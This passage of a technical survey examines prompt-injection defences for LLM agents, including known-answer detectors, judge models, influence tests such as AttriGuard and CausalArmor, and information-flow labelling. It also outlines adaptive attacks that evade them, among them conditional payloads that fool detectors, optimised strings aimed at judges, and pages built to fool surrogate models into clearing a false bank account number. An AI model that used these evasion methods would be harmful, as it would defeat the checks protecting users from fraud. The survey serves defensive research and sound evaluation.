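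DataSentinel also did worse in other researchers' tests on agents and long documents. On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found that it lowered the average success rate of fixed attacks only from 16.9% to 14.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 15.5% to 11.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. On documents of about 11,000 words, Wang and colleagues found that it flagged every clean context. When they had it check only the three passages that AttnTrace identified as most influential, false alarms fell to 6%, and the combination missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on the type. An attacker can evade the combination by keeping the payload out of the top three passages or by getting it past DataSentinel.

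### Attacks that don't need the secret key

Nasr and colleagues defeated DataSentinel with reinforcement learning. They had a language model propose payloads, scoring each one and adjusting the model's parameters to make high-scoring payloads more likely. They used two tasks from DataSentinel's evaluation, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and tried to make a model assigned one task do the other. The attack evaded DataSentinel every time, and the hijacked model was more than 80% accurate, about the same as with no detector.

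In the printed payload, the assigned task remains as a minor step in the attacker's task. The model is still told to consider the text's sentiment, but only as a clue to whether the text is spam. Nasr and colleagues think such redefinitions could be very hard to detect, because the attack doesn't change the form of the output.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the flaw lies in known-answer detection itself. The detection model reads the instruction about the key and the attacker's text in the same prompt, so the attacker's text can tell the model to return the key if the prompt contains such an instruction, and to do something else if it doesn't. The detection model returns the key, the detector classifies the text as clean, and the application's model follows the attacker's other instruction. The attack needs neither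 optimisation nor access to the model's parameters, and in its best results the detectors caught almost none of the payloads.

Fine-tuning may even help this attack, because a detection model trained to follow instructions in the suspect text should also be more likely to follow one that tells it to return the key. Liu and colleagues had tried conditional wording, and DataSentinel caught nearly all of it, but those attempts failed more because of their particular payloads than because of the strength of the detection method.

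MELON has the same weakness, since its attackers also wrote payloads that behaved differently in the checking run. Both defences kept part of the check secret, but the attackers only had to recognise the kind of check. An influence test that runs the agent on a fixed artificial task could be evaded in the same way.

### Judge models

A judge model is vulnerable to manipulation whenever it reads text that an attacker controls. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with an attack called JudgeDeceiver. The judge had to choose the best of several answers to a question. The attack added an optimised string to the attacker's answer, which made the judge choose that answer over competing answers that the attacker had not seen.

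Judges can also fail on inputs that no one has optimised to fool them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. Some judges, including large commercial models, often accepted replies that contained only a punctuation mark or a phrase announcing that a solution would follow. Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training a judge on examples of such replies. This training addresses one kind of mistake, and an attacker can still look for others.

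A judge in an influence test could probably be misled in similar ways if the attacker's text reached it, although neither study asked a judge whether a text had caused an output.

Faulty judges can also distort the experiments. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used to score attacks can be manipulated, and that a search may learn to exploit the scorer. They checked their own successful attacks by hand. This matters particularly for research on notes, which a simple program can't score. If a model scores them, an automated search might produce payloads that fool the scorer without changing the agent's beliefs, which would inflate the reported attack success rate.

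### What AttriGuard's helper models see

In AttriGuard's adaptive test, fewer than one attack in ten succeeded. He and colleagues inspected the payloads their search had produced and found that some tried to steer the defence's own rewriting and judging models. He and colleagues attribute the failure of these attempts to how little context those models receive.

The rewriting model isn't shown which call the agent has proposed, but it reads the attacker's words, so an attacker can include text aimed at it. The attack succeeds only if the rewritten text still steers the agent.

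The judge receives the user's task, the proposed call and any calls to the same function from the second run, but not the web page. Giving it more, such as tool documentation and earlier calls, brought no consistent improvement in tests by He and colleagues. To reach the judge, an attacker must get the agent to copy a message into the arguments of a tool call. A payment leaves little room for a message because its arguments are mostly names and numbers. Google's user-instruction classifier, which performed well in tests on Gemini, was similarly shielded from the untrusted text.

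A note gives an attacker far more room. If the agent saves the supplier file through a tool, the entire note becomes an argument of the tool call, which the judge has to read. An attacker could then tell the judge that the employee had approved the new account number, using a sentence that the agent copied from the supplier's page into the note. This is an inference from AttriGuard's design, because He and colleagues tested only attacks aimed at tool calls. Their sample of 61 cases is also too small to show that the judge would withstand an attack aimed solely at it.

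CausalArmor gives its cleaning model more context. That model receives the flagged text, the user's request and the definition of the proposed tool, which Kim and colleagues say helps it separate the injected command from useful facts. They prove that the chance of a malicious action during a run is at most

T × m × e^−(β + γ)

where T is the number of steps and m the number of possible malicious actions. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the user's action to a malicious one when the cleaned text is absent. γ measures how much more the cleaned text supports the user's action than a malicious one. Both are differences in log-probability, and the proof assumes that both are positive.

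For a run of ten steps with five possible malicious actions, β + γ = 10 limits the probability to about 0.2%. If β + γ is only 2, the formula gives 6.8, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. A payload that gets past the cleaning model lowers γ, possibly below zero, and the assumption behind the proof then fails. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaning model may not withstand every future disguise, and suggest replacing it as better models appear.

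### Optimising against the score

Other attacks target the number that a test calculates rather than the judge. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that such numbers can mislead, well before anyone used them to protect agents. LIME, which ContextCite adapts to language models, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both explain a model's decision by varying its input, and many of the varied inputs don't resemble real data.

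Slack and colleagues took advantage of this by building classifiers that used a sensitive attribute such as race to decide real cases, but switched to a harmless attribute when an input looked artificial. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless attribute. In that attack, the adversary built the model and the inputs were honest. In prompt injection, the adversary supplies some of the input, and someone who can only write a web page has much less control than someone who builds the model. But a payload that stays inactive in a test's re-runs relies on the same difference between real and altered inputs.

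Wang and colleagues tested a direct attack on AttnTrace's score. They optimised a string at the beginning or end of a malicious text to make the model give the attacker's answer and to minimise the attention the malicious text receives while the model writes that answer. A weight, λ, set the importance of low attention relative to getting the attacker's answer.

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and questions from NQ, with one malicious text at the end of each context. To make the attack easier, the experiment limited AttnTrace to attention from one of the model's layers, so the attacker had to suppress attention only in that layer. AttnTrace then selected one text as the most responsible for the output.

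| What the attacker optimised | Attack success, string at the beginning | Attack success, string at the end | Malicious text found in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| The wrong answer only | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Low attention only | 28% | 62% | 100% |
| Both | 94% | 98% | 100% |

AttnTrace found the malicious text behind every successful attack, and its precision and recall both stayed at 1.0. Removing that text brought the rate of wrong answers back to 2%, the same as without an attack. In an example with λ at 100, the optimisation rarely brought a malicious text's attention term below 0.3 while the attack still worked, whereas clean texts usually scored below 0.1. These scores correspond to average attention weights of about 0.003 and 0.001 per token. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is inherently difficult to write a text that produces the chosen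 answer without drawing the model's attention.

That explanation is plausible, since a model has to take information from a text to be influenced by it. But the information can also reach the output indirectly, through later tokens that carry the text's content. The experiment placed the malicious text last, where few later tokens could carry its content. It therefore didn't test malicious text in the middle of a long context, or text that the agent had already reasoned about.

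The attack minimised the average attention over all tokens of the malicious text, whereas AttnTrace averages only the five highest-weighted tokens, over random subsets of the context. An attack that targeted the highest-weighted tokens would fit the defence better. The team that built AttnTrace tested the attack on only one small model. They used gradients and didn't try the search over whole passages that defeated many detectors. The result is good evidence that a simple attention-minimising attack fails on short answers, but weak evidence about attacks on notes.

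### Measuring influence on a different model

When CausalArmor or AttnTrace measures influence on a surrogate model, it assumes that text that influences the agent also influences the surrogate. This assumption has been reliable for ordinary injections.

Wang and colleagues planted an instruction three times in long documents and collected wrong answers from several closed models. They traced the answers with AttnTrace on Llama 3.1 8B, then removed the five passages it ranked highest and asked the question again.

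| Model that gave the answer | Planted passages found | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (no surrogate needed) | 93% | 77% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% | 51% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 88% | 59% | 3% |

Using the surrogate barely reduced performance, even when it stood in for GPT-5, a much stronger model. However, the conditions were favourable because each planted instruction named both the question and the wrong answer, and almost any language model would connect such an instruction with that answer.

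Kim and colleagues tried surrogates of different sizes and from different developers to guard an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. Surrogates with more than 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those above 12 billion stopped nearly all of them. Gemma models, which come from the same company as Gemini, offered the best balance of speed and protection. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which leave-one-out scores from models of different sizes correlated at 0.94, even when one model had ten times as many parameters as the other.

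A high correlation on typical texts doesn't rule out exceptions, and an attacker can search for them. Suppose the supplier's page only implies the false account number, by referring to a sister company that shares the supplier's banking. A capable agent might infer the number when a small surrogate does not. The invented probabilities below show what CausalArmor's rule would then do with the account line.

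| | Agent's own model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the full context | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Probability without the page | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Probability without the employee's request | 0.45 | 0.005 |
| Score of the page | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Score of the request | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Verdict | Flagged | Cleared |

Attribution computed with the agent's own model would show that the page determined the line, but attribution computed with the surrogate assigns more of it to the request. No published experiment has tested this kind of payload against a surrogate, so the idea that text could influence one model and not the other is still an inference. The weaker results with small surrogates are consistent with it, as is the finding that InceptionRAG's split claims worked better on larger models. But even a weak model usually gives a number a higher probability when that number appears in its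 context. A real surrogate would therefore probably give the page a higher score than in this example, and the attacker would need a larger gap between the models.

An attacker who knows the surrogate can look for such gaps. If it is an open model, the attacker can download it, calculate the same scores and revise the page until it scores below the threshold. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the surrogate secret or changing it regularly. This should make attacks harder, since optimised strings tend to work best against the defence they were built for. But a surrogate is harder to keep secret than a random key, because the number of suitable open models is limited and an attacker can optimise against several at once.

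Running the test on the agent's own model, as AttriGuard and MELON do, avoids a mismatch between the attribution model and the agent's model. TracLLM can also work with a closed model by measuring how many words and phrases a new answer shares with the original. For a note, measuring this overlap is less precise than using probabilities, because a note with the attacker's account number may differ from the correct one by only eight digits.

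## What detector failures imply for influence tests

Adaptive attacks defeated most of the prompt-injection detectors that researchers tried them on, many of which had near-perfect results on fixed attacks. Influence tests have faced fewer adaptive attacks, and those targeted tool calls and short answers, not notes. Detectors only partly resemble an influence test on notes, so their record is a limited guide to how such a test would fare.

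### Wording and effect

A detector's output depends on the untrusted text and sometimes on the user's task. Many wordings of a payload will steer the agent equally well, so an attacker can reword it until one version passes. An influence test leaves the attacker less freedom, because its score depends on what the agent does with the text.

Suppose the agent would write a false account number with probability 0.01 without the supplier's page, and the attacker wants to raise this to 0.9. Every version of the page that achieves this has the same leave-one-out score, log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5, whether it contains a blunt order or a dull table of bank details. The attacker can lower the score only by raising the probability without the page. If a second planted text already raises that probability to 0.85, the page's score drops to 0.06. Rewording the page isn't enough to do this, since the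 attacker also has to get the second text in front of the agent.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the same action can be a legitimate continuation of the user's request or the result of an outside text, so screening content is not enough. Many detectors don't take the agent's actions as input, so some of their failures may come from missing information. An influence test does use the agent's actions, so its failure rate may differ from theirs. Two results fit this argument. The attention-minimising attack never hid a malicious text from AttnTrace, and adaptive attacks on AttriGuard succeeded in fewer than one case in ten.

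### Running the test later

A note can often wait longer for a test result than a payment can. A developer could hold new notes overnight and spend several minutes of computation on each, which would be too slow before every tool call. That would leave time to run two different tests, or to have a person check the lines that contain bank details. The developer would have to save the full context in which the agent wrote the note, because the test works by removing the web page from that context.

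An attacker also learns less from a delayed test. The automated search that beat the detectors received each detector's verdict and confidence after every attempt. An attacker who edits a supplier's page sees neither, and the first sign of success might be a payment a month later. If no payment came, the attacker wouldn't know whether the test caught the page or the agent ignored it.

An attacker can get around part of this by building a copy of the agent and the test and rehearsing attacks on it. Keeping the method secret offers only weak protection. Nasr and colleagues usually beat MELON even when their search used no information about the defence, although it could still use the agent's observed behaviour. Hiding the test's outcomes helps a developer more than hiding its design, and secrecy helps least if the attacker can rehearse on the same open models.

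### Why the comparison still has force

The argument from wording and effect assumes that the test measures influence itself, but every practical test measures a substitute, as the developers of two tests acknowledge. In the AttriGuard paper, He and colleagues treat the control effect only as an ideal to approximate, and they don't claim that each stronger level of rewriting always reduces a text's power to steer the agent. They also say AttriGuard is not provably robust, because the agent still reads the untrusted text while it plans. Kim and colleagues call leave-one-out an operational measure of influence and accept that it isn't a full causal model, since some effects appear only when several texts change together.

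Searching for text with a large effect on the agent and a small effect on the substitute is much like searching for text that steers the agent and looks harmless to a detector. Fewer texts probably meet the first description, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

Influence tests have also begun to fail in the way detectors did. MELON did worst in the adaptive test by He and colleagues, and its results depended on the agent's model even when the attacks were fixed. On average, 0.26% of those attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10.5% with Llama 3.3 70B. CausalArmor and AttriGuard both did far better in their developers' experiments than in those of Zhang and colleagues. However, Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival defence, so their figures may understate how well the two work.

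These results don't support a precise forecast. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested in more than 90% of cases, but they chose the defences to cover a range of techniques, and only MELON was an influence test in the sense used here. It would be a mistake to apply the 90% figure to a test on notes, or to accept a low attack success rate that only the test's own developers have reported.

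### What TracLLM's theorem guarantees

A mathematical guarantee could settle the matter without such a comparison, because it would cover attacks that nobody has tried. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds the responsible texts in two situations. In a *unanimity game*, the model produces the output if and only if the context contains all the responsible texts. In an *existence game*, it does so if and only if the context contains at least one of them.

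In the proof, each combination of texts has a value of one if the model produces exactly the same output from it, and zero if not. TracLLM then calculates the Shapley value of each group of texts. Adding a group with no responsible text never changes the value, so that group's Shapley value is zero. Adding a group with a responsible text raises the value from zero to one in at least one ordering, so its Shapley value is positive. If there are at most K responsible texts, at most K groups have positive Shapley values, and TracLLM keeps all of them. The same holds each time TracLLM halves the remaining groups, until only single texts remain.

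In practice, TracLLM departs from these conditions. It estimates Shapley values from random orderings, 20 of them in the main experiments. With five responsible texts in separate groups, adding a given group changes the result in a fifth of all orderings. The chance that it changes the result in none of the 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, and the group would then score zero like an innocent one. This error is small, and more orderings would shrink it. TracLLM also works with probabilities instead of ones and zeros, and it averages only the largest gains.

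Requiring an identical output causes more problems for notes. If removing an irrelevant email changes "net 30 days" to "30 days net", the email counts as partly responsible because the wording changed. Many honest notes also have no single set of texts that is either jointly necessary or individually sufficient. For example, a note might take its delivery terms from an invoice and its account number from either the vendor record or the web page, so the note depends on the invoice and one of the other two.

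Wang and colleagues' conclusion that TracLLM is hard to evade also rests on experiments with 13 existing attacks, none of which they designed to evade it. An attacker can also learn from the theorem which arrangements to avoid. For example, a payload split into two halves, with two copies of each half, falls outside both situations the theorem covers.

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee covers whether a text was responsible for the output, not whether it was malicious. TracLLM must therefore identify an honest supplier's page if that page was necessary for a note.

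### What CausalArmor's bound leaves out

CausalArmor bounds the probability of each malicious action by e^−(β + γ), then sums these bounds over all malicious actions and steps. β is the agent's preference for the user's action without the cleaned texts, and γ is the advantage the cleaned texts give that action.

The bound depends on the test flagging the payload. If CausalArmor flags nothing, it produces no cleaned text to contribute a positive γ. The payload also remains in the context used to define β, where it may make the agent prefer the malicious action, so β could be negative. The proof therefore does not cover attacks that evade the influence test, which matter most here.

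The evidence that the assumptions hold for flagged payloads is indirect. Kim and colleagues support a positive β by showing that agents usually complete ordinary tasks. They support a positive γ by showing that an injected text loses most of its influence after cleaning, but acknowledge that this does not estimate γ for every malicious action. They recommend combining CausalArmor with limited tool permissions, user confirmation for risky actions and monitoring, rather than relying on it alone for safety.

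The bound also assumes a short list of malicious actions. An agent may have only five tools that an attacker could misuse, but a false claim can appear in far more versions of a note. With two choices of wording at each of 20 places, a note has about a million versions. If β + γ is 10, the limit on the probability of one version is about 0.005%, but the limits for a million versions add up to about 48, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Testing only the account line, in a fixed format, would reduce the number of versions.

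### From tool calls to notes

This difference in output size affects the experiments as well as the proofs. AttriGuard, the influence test with the best adaptive results, excludes attacks that only change the agent's text. When the agent proposes no tool call, AttriGuard returns the agent's answer without running the test. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark that labels the causes of unsafe actions, refusals and actions that serve the user's task, leaves a similar gap. In one of its examples, an instruction in memory causes a later disclosure, but the action to be explained is the disclosure, not the writing of the memory.

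Tool calls are easier to compare because a program can check the function name and each argument, but small differences still cause errors. A GPT-4.1 mini agent with AttriGuard completed 70.6% of ordinary tasks when a judge model could accept slightly different arguments, and 64.7% when the arguments had to match exactly.

Exact matching would fail for most notes. If a note has ten lines and a second run reproduces each one word for word with probability 0.9, the whole note matches only 35% of the time, so about two thirds of benign notes would appear to have changed. A judge model can compare meanings instead, but it then reads text that the attacker may have influenced.

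For some facts, a developer can avoid this by comparing specific fields. A program can extract the account number from both runs and check whether all eight digits match, however the agent worded the rest. A small experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that tracing can also work when the wrong answer is very close to the right one. They wrote ten wrong answers, each differing from the right one by a single word, and planted instructions to give them. TracLLM flagged 69% of the malicious passages and no harmless ones. This is encouraging for account numbers, although the planted texts were open instructions.

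Fields don't cover everything an attacker might want to change in a note. A page could lead the agent to call a supplier "well established" or to leave out a warning about unpaid debts. Testing the note line by line would miss the omission, because there is no line to test. Testing the whole note might detect it, but would also detect every other difference the page made.

### What a cleared note is worth

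The damage from an evaded test depends on how often attacks occur and what share of them the test catches. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 notes, 1% of which contain an attacker's false claim, and the test wrongly flags 5% of the honest notes. The table compares a detection rate of 90%, which a developer might measure on fixed attacks, with a rate of 40% after attackers adapt. All the figures are invented.

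| | 90% of attacks detected | 40% of attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked notes flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Attacked notes cleared | 10 | 60 |
| Honest notes flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Honest notes cleared | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Chance that a cleared note was attacked | 0.11% | 0.63% |
| Chance that a flagged note was attacked | 15.4% | 7.5% |

The chance that a cleared note was attacked rises almost sixfold but stays below the 1% expected with no test, so even the weakened test provides some information. Because attacks are rare, the great majority of cleared notes in both columns had not been attacked.

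The developer might not notice the change, because the total number of alarms falls from 585 to 535, which could easily happen in a quieter month. To discover that detection had dropped to 40%, someone would have to plant known attacks or investigate the cleared notes.

An average over all notes can also hide a concentration of attacks. If attackers target files on new suppliers and reach 10% of them, the chance that a cleared file was attacked is 1.2% with the stronger test and 6.6% with the weaker one. A developer might accept a 1.2% chance for a delivery address but would be unlikely to accept 6.6% for a bank account.

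### Labelling by exposure

A developer can avoid measuring influence by marking a note as untrusted whenever the agent read untrusted text before writing it. This method, labelling by exposure, comes from *information-flow control*, an older branch of computer security that attaches labels to data and tracks them through a program.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents. In its system, FIDES, each message and tool result has a confidentiality label and an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have tampered with the data. Anything made from several pieces gets its labels from theirs, and one untrusted piece makes the whole untrusted. Other systems have similar rules. In *APPA* (2026), new data can tighten the restrictions on a run but never loosen them. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*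 (2026), which protects private data, a summary inherits the labels of every record it draws on, even if it paraphrases the records.

An attacker can't remove an exposure label by rewording the page, splitting the payload or waiting for another session, because the label doesn't depend on what the text does. Correct labels mark every attacked note, but they also raise a great many false alarms. If 80% of honest notes follow some untrusted reading, exposure labelling would mark 8,020 of the 10,000 notes in the example above, and only 1.2% of those would be attacked. The 1,980 unmarked notes would all be clean.

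*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. The supplier file comes close to this because, after the agent opens the web page, the whole note becomes untrusted, including an account number the agent copied correctly from the vendor record.

The label has to stay on the note until someone uses it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies three ways an attacker can remove the label: the agent summarises the text in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted texts appear to confirm one another. Louck's system records the source of a note when the agent writes it, and anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted. A payment based on such a note needs support from two independent trusted sources, or a new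 approval from the user for that exact payment. For the supplier's account, the vendor record and a confirmation from the bank could provide this support, but two copies of the web page could not.

In Louck's benchmark, attacks that hid a note's origin succeeded in up to 68% of cases against other defences and in none against this one, across eight models. Louck also used a program to check all 3,270 states that a small model of the system can reach. These results depend on correct labels, and a hacked vendor database would still count as trusted. The guarantee covers consequential actions such as payments, but not answers that merely repeat a false claim, so the system shows such answers with their source.

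### Combining labels with influence

Influence scores could make exposure labels less crude. *GIF* (2026) proposes slightly changing the numbers that represent each part of the input and measuring how far the model's output probabilities shift. Parts that cause little shift count as contributing little information. A developer could then drop the web page's label from a line that the page hardly affected. But the score is again only a substitute for influence, so an attacker could look for text whose score doesn't match its influence.

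Costa and colleagues discuss a safer variant by Siddiqui and colleagues, which keeps the labels of the influential inputs and then regenerates the output. If the model does this without the other inputs, those inputs cannot have directly influenced the final wording.

For notes, this would make a mistaken score much less dangerous. Suppose the page led the agent to write the false account number, but an evasive payload gave the page a score near zero. The developer removes the page and any reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, then has the agent rewrite the account line. The false number disappears unless another text supplies it. If the page had only repeated the vendor record, the agent writes the correct number from the record. The developer keeps the line written without the page in both cases. This application to notes is an inference, and it would fail if the attacker's claim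 survived in another text that the developer wrongly trusted.

### CaMeL and the cost of isolation

A system can keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions, instead of removing labels afterwards. In CaMeL, developed by Debenedetti and colleagues, a model first writes a plan from the user's request alone. The system then carries out the plan, and the planning model never reads the web pages or emails that come back. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this design to the Dual LLM pattern, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison. The planner handles untrusted data only through variables, which it can pass to tools without reading their contents. A second, quarantined model may read the contents, but it has no tools.

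FIDES uses variables more selectively, hiding data in them only when reading it would add restrictions to the planner's context. When the planner needs a fact from a hidden page, the quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format, such as an eight-digit number, which leaves little room for an instruction to get through. The number may still be false, so the developer needs a rule requiring account numbers to come from a trusted source.

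Isolation makes some tasks difficult. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, nobody can write the plan before reading the list. He et al. compared CaMeL with AttriGuard on 92 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, and measured the time per task under one of their attacks.

| Agent model | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.6% | 11 |
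| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 38.0% | 165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 67.4% | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 37.0% | 105 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 54.3% | 41 |

Both defences stopped every fixed attack, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks and took much longer. AttriGuard's lead over an undefended Gemini agent is only nine tasks and may be partly due to chance.

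The comparison favours AttriGuard in one respect, because He et al. measured its task completion with the middle level of rewriting but used the strongest level in the adaptive test. On GPT-4.1 mini, moving from the middle to the strongest level lowered task completion from 70.6% to 67.6%. They did not run the adaptive search against CaMeL. CaMeL's protection comes from keeping the attacker's text away from the planner, so it should depend less on wording.

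Isolation does not always reduce task completion so much. Costa and colleagues report that, with security rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more on OpenAI's o1. The basic agent failed tasks because its whole context became untrusted as soon as it read anything from outside. With the rules off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because of its extra machinery. FIDES needs the rules to be secure, since practical attacks worked against every agent design, including FIDES, when Costa and colleagues removed the rules.

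### Testing a test for notes

A developer who prefers an influence test to these stricter designs needs to know how well it works against someone trying to beat it. For notes, a sound experiment would use pairs of pages that differ only in the attacker's changes. The agent would write a note from each page, and the experimenters would check whether the false claim appears. They would count the attack as successful only if the claim appears and the test clears the line containing it. Both conditions are necessary because the test may catch a false claim that the agent repeats, and it may clear a note simply because the payload had no effect.

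The attacker should know the test's design, receive its verdict and score after each attempt, and be free to rehearse on the surrogate model if the test uses one. Because a real attacker working with notes would see much less, the experimenters should repeat the search without the verdicts and scores and report both results. The difference would show how much protection the delay provides, which so far has been argued but not measured.

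The search has to include arrangements that weaken particular tests, such as a number repeated on several pages, a claim split between two documents, or a page that the agent reasons about at length before writing. Nasr and colleagues recommend human testers as well as automated search, and ask developers to release defences that outsiders can easily try to break. Testers should first confirm that each payload works on an undefended agent, because blocking an attack that would have failed anyway is not evidence that the defence works.

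Results on honest notes matter as much as results on attacked ones. The experimenters should fix the threshold before the attack begins and report false alarms at that threshold, including on notes that properly take facts from untrusted pages. Otherwise, a developer could get a high detection rate by flagging every fact that came from the web. A program can score the notes for account numbers and names, but people should check at least the apparent successes for vaguer claims, since a search can find notes that fool a judge model.

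The sample also has to be large enough for the claim. If none of 61 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent cases with no successes. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers no stronger than those tested. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an experiment can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken.
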